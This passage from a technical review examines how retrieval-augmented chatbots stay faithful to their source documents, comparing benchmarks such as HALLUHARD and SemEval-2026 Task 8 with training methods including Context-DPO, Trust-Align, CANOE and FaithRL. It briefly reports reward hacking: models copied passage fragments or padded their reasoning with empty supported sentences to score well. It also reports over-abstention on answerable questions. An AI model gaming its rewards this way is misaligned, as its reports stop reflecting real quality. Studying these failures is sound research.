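| Llama 3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning for the task improved both models. But moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 without this fine-tuning added 8.3 points, almost as much as fine-tuning Llama 2 did. Fine-tuning also helped Llama 3 less than half as much as it helped Llama 2, even though the Llama 3 version of ChatQA had extra training data about finance. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but the benefit will probably shrink as developers include more document tasks in their standard training.

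Removing the second stage of training hurt most, lowering the average score over all ten datasets from 54.1 to 43.2. Leaving out only the 7,000 new conversations lowered it to 49.0. Overall, conversations generated by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as those written by people, but the human-written ones gave better results on two datasets that contain unanswerable questions.

Liu and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that ChatQA surpassed GPT-4. ChatQA's Llama 2 version averaged 54.1 across the ten datasets, and GPT-4 averaged 53.9. Nine of the ten datasets were scored with F1, which favours models that have learned to write short answers. When people compared the accuracy of the two models' answers, they called 69% of pairs a tie, preferred ChatQA in 14% and GPT-4 in 17%. The Llama 3 version had a clearer lead in the automatic scores. None of these scores measures faithfulness,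 so a correct answer with an unsupported detail could still score well.

The researchers also fine-tuned the retriever on conversations. With the whole conversation as its query, the original retriever found the right passage among its top results 73.1% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 80.7%, about the same as rewriting the query with GPT-3.5 (80.1%). This may explain why using the whole conversation as the query worked badly in MTRAG, where Katsis and colleagues used standard search engines that hadn't been trained on conversations.

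Improving the retriever had a smaller effect on the answers than training the model that wrote them. On the five datasets that needed retrieval, going back to the original retriever lowered the score by 1.8 points, while omitting the second stage of training lowered it by 8.4. As in Shuster and colleagues' study, more text didn't help, and the score was 40.7 with ten passages compared with 42.3 with five.

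### Web search in 2026

By 2026 the most common form of retrieval in a chatbot was a web search that the model itself could call. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models with and without web search. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

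For every topic except programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then checked up to five claims from each reply:

1. It extracts a claim and the source cited for it.
2. It searches the web and opens promising sources in full, including PDFs, with up to five rounds of searching.
3. It picks out the most relevant parts of the text.
4. It decides whether the source exists as described, and whether the source supports the claim.

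A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the benchmark covers facts that change over time, when it was designed to exclude them. Many earlier judges read only the snippets on a search results page and could easily have missed this error.

For programming, the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one makes the whole reply a hallucination. The average rates below therefore combine shares of claims with shares of replies:

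| Topic | Claude Opus 4.5, no search → search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. This is a fairly clean test of retrieval because it compares the same model with and without search. Search helped most with research and medicine, where a model without it has to recall both a specific finding and where it appeared. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases or to Claude on programming.

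The 60% figure includes true claims with a wrong or missing source, so it doesn't mean that 60% of Claude's claims were false. Citing a precise source from memory is very hard. The drop to 30% reflects improvements in both the facts and the citations.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured faulty references separately from claims that the source didn't support. With search, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the models often cited real sources that didn't support what they wrote.

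Some of these failures may come from the search tool. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, so the gap between them may partly reflect the kinds of sources they chose.

The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. This check covered only about 120 claims, all from the research questions.

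On the same benchmark, the average rate without search fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning. This 11-point drop is a rough estimate of the effect of using a newer model. Giving GPT-5.2 a search tool lowered the rate by 15.6 points, and turning on reasoning lowered it by 5 points. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about the two models' training to show what caused the improvement.

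Errors also persisted across turns in these conversations, like those in the previous section. On topics that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, probably because users' questions became narrower.

The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and their developers have since replaced them all, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to models in late 2026. The study's finding that a real, relevant citation can accompany a claim the source doesn't support is more likely to still apply.

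### The SemEval competition

SemEval is a yearly series of language processing competitions. Task 8 in 2026 used the MTRAG benchmarks and had three parts: finding passages, answering from passages the organisers supplied, and doing both. For the parts that involved answering, the overall score was the harmonic mean of scores for similarity to a reference answer, quality according to an LLM judge, and faithfulness. A harmonic mean is low if any one of the scores is low. The official version also applied MTRAG's rule for abstentions.

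The leading search systems mainly combined existing tools. According to *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026), the winner rewrote each question in five ways, searched with each version, merged the results and re-ranked them with another model. Meng and Ilvovsky finished third of 38 teams without fine-tuning any models. They raised their search score on the development data from 0.35 to 0.49 (out of 1) by rewriting questions, combining keyword search with search by meaning, and re-ranking the results.

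The three best systems for the combined task also used general-purpose models zero-shot to write the answers. The winner used GPT-4o and scored 0.586, and the runner-up used Llama 3.3 70B and scored 0.580. Both models were old by 2026, so a strong search pipeline could apparently make up for an older answering model.

*H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 zero-shot and scored only 0.324, so a newer model did not guarantee a good result. The LLM judge gave the answers 0.65 for quality, but they scored just 0.27 for faithfulness. The low overall score is weak evidence about GPT-5 itself, because the system's search was weaker than the leading systems' and its prompt included instructions to sound conversational and avoid mentioning "the context". GPT-5 also read whole documents, while the benchmark works with short passages, so some claims counted as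 unsupported may have had support elsewhere in a document.

Good search didn't guarantee good answers. The system in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen et al., 2026) came second in search but 20th of 29 in the combined task, mainly because it had no explicit way to handle unanswerable questions. Its answers tended to match the reference answers more closely when the search results were better, but search quality had almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.08). This makes sense because a model can report an irrelevant passage faithfully.

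#### RaguTeam's ensemble

RaguTeam, a group from Novosibirsk State University, placed first among the 26 teams that answered from supplied passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects an answer from each of seven language models, has GPT-4o-mini score every answer for faithfulness to the passages, and returns the one with the highest score. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.748 for the best single model, GLM-4.6, and 0.639 for the organisers' strongest baseline, GPT-OSS-120B.

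Much of this lead probably came from a flaw in the test. All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a program could identify them without reading anything. RaguTeam's system replaced its answer to each with "I don't have an answer", which earned full marks. In real use, a search almost always returns some passages, and the hard part is noticing that they don't contain the answer.

On the 285 answerable questions, the ensemble scored 0.785 and GLM-4.6 with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 0.782. A difference of 0.003 is hardly evidence that the ensemble didn't depend on the flaw, though Bondarenko and colleagues take it as proof. The judge did improve the results, since choosing among the seven answers at random scored 0.760 and the judge's choices raised the faithfulness score from 0.92 to almost 1.

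Selecting for faithfulness had a drawback on vague questions, where the right reply is usually to ask what the user means. The ensemble scored 0.367 on these, below GLM-4.6 with worked examples (0.381), because the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. Worked examples raised GLM-4.6's score more than a carefully refined instruction did, by 3.7 points on vague questions and 0.4 points on answerable ones.

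#### Whether fine-tuning helped

One of RaguTeam's seven models, the 7-billion-parameter Meno-Lite-0.1, had received extra training for tasks that include answering from retrieved text. The judge chose its answer in two of 424 cases, and removing it changed the score on answerable questions by 0.2 points out of 100. By itself it scored 0.59, the lowest of the seven but close to the 0.61 of a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

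That result doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped, if at all, because Bondarenko and colleagues built Meno-Lite from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't among the other six models in the ranking. The success of the zero-shot systems also doesn't show that fine-tuning fails. The competition provided only 842 training examples, which Meng and Ilvovsky considered too few to fine-tune a model reliably, whereas ChatQA's second stage alone used 7,000 conversations and several large datasets.

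The scores for the competition's parts don't isolate the effect of search either. The best score was 0.783 when systems were given passages and 0.586 when they had to find their own, but different teams achieved these scores with different models, and only the systems given passages could benefit when a passage was empty. To find out whether fine-tuning is worthwhile, a developer would need to test a current model on the same passages before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the passages support its answers. ChatQA came close to this with older models, but its scores mostly measured overlap with reference answers.

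## Training models to stay with the documents

Further training can make a model more or less faithful to the documents, depending on the examples and rewards used in training. Many early researchers used the human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia as examples of good answers.

### Learning from unfaithful replies

In the 2022 audit that found unsupported content in 62% of these replies, Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on the collection. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each:

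| Source of replies | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Supported and helpful | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7% | 42.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-2 with control tokens | 31.0% | 5.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced unsupported content in 81.2% of its replies. People mostly mixed supported and unsupported material, while GPT-2 usually included no supported material. DoHA, which processes the source and the conversation separately, produced unsupported content in 68.5% of its replies, close enough to the human rate that the difference could be chance.

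The human replies came from the training conversations and the models' replies from the test conversations, so the two samples aren't perfectly matched. This mismatch probably doesn't explain GPT-2's result, because its rate was also about 15 points above the human rate on two other collections, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might exaggerate the faults in its training data:

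- During training, the model predicts each token from the human writer's earlier tokens. In use, it continues from its own, so one unsupported word can lead to more.
- Training pushes the model to give some probability to every example reply, including the bad ones, and a few of these can distort what it learns.
- The researchers had the models pick tokens partly at random. If the most probable reply is usually faithful, random picks will sometimes lead away from it.
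- The models may have picked up habits from the internet text used in pretraining.

They tested none of these. The third would have been easy to check by making the models always choose the most probable token.

The last model in the table used control tokens, which are labels added to the model's input. In training, the labels show whether each example reply avoids the first person, shares many words with the source, and is entailed by the source. The model learns which kind of reply goes with which label. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the labels for a reply with all three properties.

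This reduced unsupported replies to 36.0%, but another 42.0% were uncooperative. Most of those copied large parts of the source without fitting them to the conversation. Only 19.5% of the model's replies were both supported and helpful, a smaller share than among human replies. On the other two collections, control tokens reduced unsupported replies only to about the human rate.

### Correcting the examples

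A developer could instead fix the training data. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had workers edit 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. They replaced unsupported claims with supported ones, added content to vague replies, and made uncooperative replies fit the conversation. The workers had to paraphrase the source rather than copy it, and to admit when the source didn't answer the question.

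In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The original reply is "I absolutely love to surf", followed by a phrase from the source. In the edited reply, the speaker explains that a bot can't surf and then describes what surfers do.

Workers changed 84.7% of the replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original collection.

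The researchers also tested two training methods designed to reduce hallucination. Loss truncation drops the examples that the model finds hardest to predict, on the assumption that many of these contain unsupported claims. Contrastive training shows the model a faithful reply alongside up to eight unfaithful ones and adds this loss, which training tries to make small:

L = −log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

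Here c is a list of numbers that represents the conversation and the source, and x⁺ is a similar list for the faithful reply. The sum covers all candidate replies x′. The product c · x is a matching score, so the fraction is the faithful reply's share of the total. With one unfaithful reply and equal scores, the fraction is 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. If the faithful reply scores 2 higher, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

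The researchers created unfaithful replies by changing names or verbs in the source and having a model answer from the altered text. They also used replies the workers had labelled as hallucinations.

Annotators then judged 200 replies from each version of T5. They also rated how cooperative the faithful replies were, from 1 to 4:

| Training data | Method | Unsupported replies | Cooperativeness |
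|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Standard | 55.8% | 2.97 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Control tokens | 44.2% | 1.97 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 |
| FaithDial | Standard | 23.2% | 3.63 |
| FaithDial | Control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 |
| FaithDial | Loss truncation | 24.2% | 3.59 |
| FaithDial | Contrastive | 19.9% | 3.79 |

Correcting the data helped far more than changing the training method. It lowered the hallucination rate by 32.6 points, compared with 13.3 for loss truncation on the original data. On FaithDial, contrastive training improved on the standard method by only about seven replies in 200. T5's replies still contained hallucinations about four times as often as the edited replies it was trained on.

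The biggest difference was on unanswerable questions. T5 trained contrastively on FaithDial handled 83.2% of them properly, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on the original data with loss truncation. The two models differ in both data and training method. The data probably matter more, because about half of the FaithDial conversations in a small sample contained an unanswerable question and a response in which the speaker acknowledged this.

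GPT-2 and T5 are long obsolete, and today's models start from much better general training. Newer methods mostly train them to make one reply more likely than another.

### Preferring the passage's answer

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models on questions that each came with two replies and passages containing false statements. In one example, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and name Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who leads the country Moore is a citizen of. The faithful reply uses the passages to arrive at Komšić, while the "stubborn" reply uses real facts to arrive at Charles III.

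The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of replies, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x stands for the passages and the question, y_w is the faithful reply and y_l is the stubborn one. π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the original.

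At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful reply and halves that of the stubborn one. The expression in the outer brackets is then 1.39, σ gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can also reduce it just by making the stubborn reply less likely.

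The table shows how often models gave the passage's answer to questions about a single altered fact:

| Model | Original | With a special prompt | Fine-tuned on faithful replies only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

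Context-DPO worked much better than the prompt, which helped three of the four models. The trained models also followed altered passages from another dataset, Natural Questions, 89% to 98% of the time. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that uses no documents, changed by at most about two points, so the training apparently didn't damage their factual knowledge.

A later study casts doubt on Bi and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning on faithful replies alone isn't enough. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), Si, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 questions with correct answers and no bad replies. The model's accuracy on Bi and colleagues' benchmark rose from 58.2% to 70.3%, almost as high as with Context-DPO (72.9%). The choice of examples or settings may therefore explain the poor result in the table.

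Si and colleagues also found that Context-DPO made models worse on the false passages in FaithEval, such as the one about magnetic wood. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 52.0% to 37.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 56.1% to 45.7%. FaithEval's questions are multiple-choice, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores too, so the models may have become worse at the format rather than less likely to follow the passage. Either way, Context-DPO's improvement didn't carry over to a closely related test. The drops are too large to dismiss, even though Si and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

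Context-DPO also trained models only on passages that contained an answer. The training therefore included no examples in which abstaining was right, a gap that matters for the museum.

### Learning to cite and abstain

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, used DPO to teach both skills. Their method, Trust-Align, targets five errors: inaccurate answers, answers to unanswerable questions, unnecessary abstentions, redundant citations, and citations that don't support the claim. They built the training data in four steps:

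1. They collected about 10,000 questions and found documents that answer each one.
2. They made about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. In some, all the documents were on a similar subject but lacked the answer.
3. For the preferred reply, GPT-4 joined known correct claims into a text with citations. If the documents lacked the answer, the preferred reply was an abstention.
4. For the rejected reply, they ran a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the combinations. It made at least one of the five errors in about 40,000 cases, and they kept roughly the worst half.

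This produced 19,000 pairs of replies. Song and colleagues compared Trust-Align with FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite. The table covers Llama-3-8B on ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions. The published scores imply the percentages in the middle columns, and the citation score, out of 100, combines whether citations support the claims with whether they are needed:

| System | Answered when the documents had an answer | Answered when they didn't | Citation score |
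|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples in the prompt | 2% | 0.3% | 86.5 |
| FRONT | 99.8% | 98% | 66.1 |
| Trust-Align without abstention examples | 100% | 100% | 81.4 |
| Trust-Align | 68% | 35% | 88.3 |

Of the four, only Trust-Align responded very differently to the two kinds of question. Without the abstention examples, the model answered every question.

But the model also abstained on about 32% of the answerable questions. Some of these may be borderline, since a question counted as answerable if the documents supported even one of the expected claims. Even so, a museum would probably not consider its chatbot improved if it declined to answer a third of the questions the museum's website could answer.

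The same training data affected a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, differently. It abstained on only 11% of the answerable questions but answered about 58% of the unanswerable ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a dataset that makes one model suitably cautious will do the same for another.

### Rewards that a program can check

DPO needs pairs of replies prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own replies and rewards the better ones. Several recent studies use a version called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question and a program scores each. The advantage of reply i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

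A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four replies earn rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Training then makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

#### CANOE

Si and colleagues applied this to faithfulness with a method called CANOE. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each one. The answers come from the database, so a program can check replies without human labels. Some of the 10,000 questions are simple, while others require several facts, mix unrelated passages, or include false passages.

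At first, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct short answers. It learned to copy fragments of the passage, even in tasks that called for full sentences. GPT-4o rated the quality of the model's longer replies at 23.5 out of 100, down from 64.3 before training. The automatic faithfulness score became useless, because the passage always supports a fragment copied from it.

CANOE avoids this by requiring a long answer followed by a short one, and adds up three rewards of 1 point each:

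- The short answer matches the known answer.
- The model can still find the known answer when the long answer replaces the passage.
- The reply follows the required format.

With these rewards, quality rose to 79.7. Average accuracy and faithfulness over eleven datasets rose from 57.4 to 73.6 for Llama-3-8B and from 60.2 to 72.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Si and colleagues emphasise that these small models beat GPT-4o, which averaged 65.3. That lead comes from short questions whose passages always contain the answer, most of them with false passages. The Llama version scored 74.6 on FaithEval, compared with 47.5 for GPT-4o. On tasks closer to normal use, GPT-4o was still ahead:

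| Task | Llama-3-8B | With CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages | 44.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Long answers from a passage | 58.5 | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| News summaries | 64.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |

The reward for the long answer also has a loophole, because it checks only that the answer is present. If the question were about Super Mario's country of origin, "Super Mario comes from Japan and first appeared in 1975" would earn full marks even if the passage gave no date. Such unsupported additions are among the most common errors in long replies.

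An example from Si and colleagues shows a related risk. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the original Qwen model replied that the passages didn't specify. After training, it found a sitcom episode in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be a common Greek expression. The researchers present this as an improvement, and the guess is a good one, but the original reply may have been better by a strict standard of faithfulness.

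#### Rewarding the reasoning

Another problem with checking only the final answer is that reasoning models can reach a correct one through unsupported steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The weakest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 67.4% of questions about news articles faithfully, but every sentence of its reasoning was supported in only 6% of replies. Many of the unsupported sentences were irrelevant to the answer, and all the key steps were supported in 39% of replies.

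To find out whether these errors matter when the answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported steps. The DeepSeek model got 59.5% of these questions wrong, and Qwen3-1.7B got 48.8% wrong. These figures overstate the problem because the researchers kept the hardest of five questions for each case. Still, the results suggest some of the steps reflected real misreadings of the article.

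Nie and colleagues' method, FaithRL, uses a small classifier to check each sentence of the reasoning against the documents. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, supported sentences get 1 and unsupported ones get −1. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. Comparing the two versions, which share the same beginning, helps to show which step caused the problem.

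The models soon learned to score well with the classifier by writing supported sentences that added nothing. For example, a model could increase its reward by restating that the museum closes on Mondays. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for sentences very similar to an earlier one, and reduced it further each time the model repeated the same point. A separate penalty discouraged repeated phrases.

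The table gives averages over five datasets. Each cell shows the percentage of faithful answers, according to an LLM judge, and then a correctness score out of 100 based on word overlap:

| Model | Original | Reward for answers only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

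Rewarding only the answer made Qwen3-1.7B less faithful and hardly more correct. It made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful. FaithRL avoided both problems, but it mostly improved Qwen3-1.7B's correctness and raised the faithfulness of its answers by only 1.3 points.

FaithRL also reduced unsupported reasoning. When the DeepSeek model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A model other than the training classifier judged the sentences, so the improvement doesn't come only from learning that classifier's quirks. All the questions were meant to be answerable from their documents, so the study doesn't show whether FaithRL helps models decline to answer when they should.

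#### Rewarding both decisions

The paired training by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, used these rewards:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | 1 |

These numbers determine how cautious the model should be. Suppose it thinks that the passage is sufficient with probability s, and that its answer would then be right with probability p. The expected reward is sp − (1 − s) for answering and (1 − s) − s for abstaining. Answering is better when

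s > 2 / (3 + p)

A model that is sure of reading a sufficient passage correctly (p = 1) should answer if the probability that the passage is sufficient (s) is above 50%. A model with no chance of reading it correctly (p = 0) should still answer if s is above 67%, because when the passage is sufficient, the reward is higher for a wrong answer than for an abstention. That seems a poor rule for questions about drug doses. A developer who wanted more caution could penalise wrong answers more heavily.

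### New subjects and conversations

A museum's documents will differ from any public training set, so a training method is useful only if its benefits carry over to new documents. The FaithDial results were fairly encouraging. On TopicalChat, 41.0% of replies from T5 trained on FaithDial were unsupported, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the rates were 48.4% and 68.4%. However, most of the human replies in these two collections are unfaithful, so models trained on them are weak baselines. The FaithDial model's rate was also about twice as high on these two collections as on Wizard of Wikipedia.

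Trust-Align made Llama-3-8B more cautious on unfamiliar material. Song and colleagues tested the trained model on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists that they hadn't used in training. Its overall score, which averages measures of answering, abstaining and citing, was 54.9 out of 100, close to GPT-4's 54.7. But the published figures imply that the model abstained on roughly 60% of the questions that could be answered from the documents. They also imply that only about 31% of all the questions were answerable, which favours a cautious model.

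Zhang and colleagues' paired training carried over better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from Wikipedia-based datasets and tested it on passages from Bi and colleagues' benchmark, which they hadn't used in training:

| | True passages, before → after | False passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without sufficient evidence | 45.9% → 11.0% | 47.0% → 12.3% |
| Abstained despite sufficient evidence | 3.8% → 9.1% | 18.5% → 19.2% |
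| Right on both versions of the question | 45.1% → 76.0% | 19.1% → 42.4% |

The model answered far fewer questions without evidence and abstained unnecessarily only a little more often. Qwen3-4B improved less. The share it got right on both versions rose from 59.3% to 75.6% for true passages and from 29.6% to 39.7% for false ones. However, the test passages were short and clean, unlike the mixed results of a real search.

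None of these newer methods has been shown to work in conversation. Si and colleagues' training questions were all single-turn, and Nie and colleagues say their results don't establish whether FaithRL helps in dialogue. Training a model to trust the text in its prompt could even backfire in conversation, because the prompt also contains the model's earlier replies and the user's guesses. A sensible test would be to put false claims in earlier turns and check whether the model still relies on the documents.

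The evidence from 2024 to 2026 also comes from small models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI's results with missing images show that even a large developer's new model can do worse than the previous version. Developers therefore need to repeat their faithfulness tests whenever they change models, even if the new model is better in other ways.

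## Controlling and checking answers without retraining

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, because they reach it only through another company's service. They can still change its instructions and check its replies before users see them. Some can also change the method for picking each token.

### Instructions

Telling a model to stick to the documents helps a little. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on passages containing false statements. The standard prompt told the models to answer using the passage, and a stricter one told them to follow it even if it contradicted what they knew. The stricter prompt raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3 out of 100 on passages with a swapped answer, and from 63.6 to 64.8 on the false passages in FaithEval.

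A second measurement suggests why the gain was small. Lee and colleagues replaced the instruction with one telling the model to ignore the passage and, separately, replaced the passage with one about something else. They measured how far each change lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer. In the median model, changing the passage had about 22 times the effect of changing the instruction.

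The effect of a prompt also varies between models. The special prompt in Bi and colleagues' tests helped three models but not the fourth.

An instruction can also reduce wrong answers just by making a model answer less often. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with passages that were true but about the wrong year, place or person, like last year's price list. On questions the models could already answer from memory, seeing only such a passage led them to its wrong answer 29.3% of the time. Telling them to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain roughly halved these errors, mostly because they abstained more. Abstaining is what the museum wants if this year's list is missing, but the instruction also made the models less accurate when they had the right passage.

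Supplying the right passage worked much better. It cut the error rate from 29.3% to 0.9% when the misleading passage was true but out of date or about something else. When the misleading passage made a false claim about the right year or place, the rate fell from 75.4% to 21.0%. In this second case, the models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, but only 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first.

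Instructions about when to abstain have had mixed results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, because wrong answers were penalized. The models' abstention rates barely changed, although the test didn't involve documents. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), by contrast, negative examples in the prompt, which hint that a question may have no answer, made the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B abstain too often.

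### Quoting before answering

A developer can ask the model to copy out the relevant sentences before answering. This gives the user something to check, but it can be slow. *SelfElicit* (2025) found that it made responses take about ten times as long on average, an increase of 878% for Llama 3.1 8B and 939% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The increase was probably this large because the answers were short. The paper's own method, which uses signals inside the model to locate the evidence, did better in 40 of 48 comparisons and added only about 3% to 5% as much time. Asking the models to reason step by step gave no consistent improvement.

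When models quote evidence from a document, the quoted text usually does appear in it. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 quoted evidence reliably on most of its datasets. The exception was Evidence Inference, possibly because its documents are long.

A program can check whether a quote appears in its source. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used this check on quotes that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to support facts it had extracted from papers. The program failed to find 6.1% to 7.7% of the quotes, depending on how close a match it required. Excluding quotes about tables and figures lowered the rate to between 0.6% and 1.4%, so many of the missing quotes may have been descriptions of a table rather than invented sentences.

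The program accepted any text that was at least 70% to 80% similar to the source, which is risky for short statements. "Entry is not free for visitors under 18" is very similar to the sentence on the museum's page but means the opposite. An exact match is safer for ordinary text. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes constraining the model's choice of tokens so that it can only quote exactly. For example, after "Entry is free for", the model could choose only "visitors".

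*ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for questions about research papers, goes further and answers only with text copied word for word from the documents. Its prompt tells the model not to paraphrase and to return an empty list when a document contains nothing relevant. This suits a researcher who will read the passages anyway, but works less well for the museum's visitors. A parent who asked "And for me?" would get either nothing or the sentence about under-18s, with no explanation.

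Prompts also affect how faithful a system appears in tests. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used two prompts, one of which asked for a single concise sentence based only on the context. The same judge gave the two sets of answers consistently different faithfulness scores. If two published systems used different prompts, the prompts may explain part of the difference between their scores.

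### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) changes the token probabilities directly. In the version that Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the model predicts each token twice, once with the document and once without it. The new probability of a token is proportional to

p(with document)^(1+a) / p(without document)^a

The number a controls the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives the ordinary prediction. Dividing by the second probability lowers the scores of tokens that are likely even without the document.

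Suppose the museum used to close on Tuesdays, and the model learned this in training. The page now says Monday:

| | "Monday" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| With the document | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| CAD, a = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CAD, a = 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

At a = 1, "Monday" gets 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 and "Tuesday" gets 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the last row. Without CAD, Tuesday is still the more likely answer when the model has the document, but the document makes Monday four and a half times as likely as before, and CAD amplifies that change.

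In early results, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, a base model from 2023, rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with a swapped answer and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original passages. But the accuracy of FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions and to answer these questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original passages.

#### When it backfires

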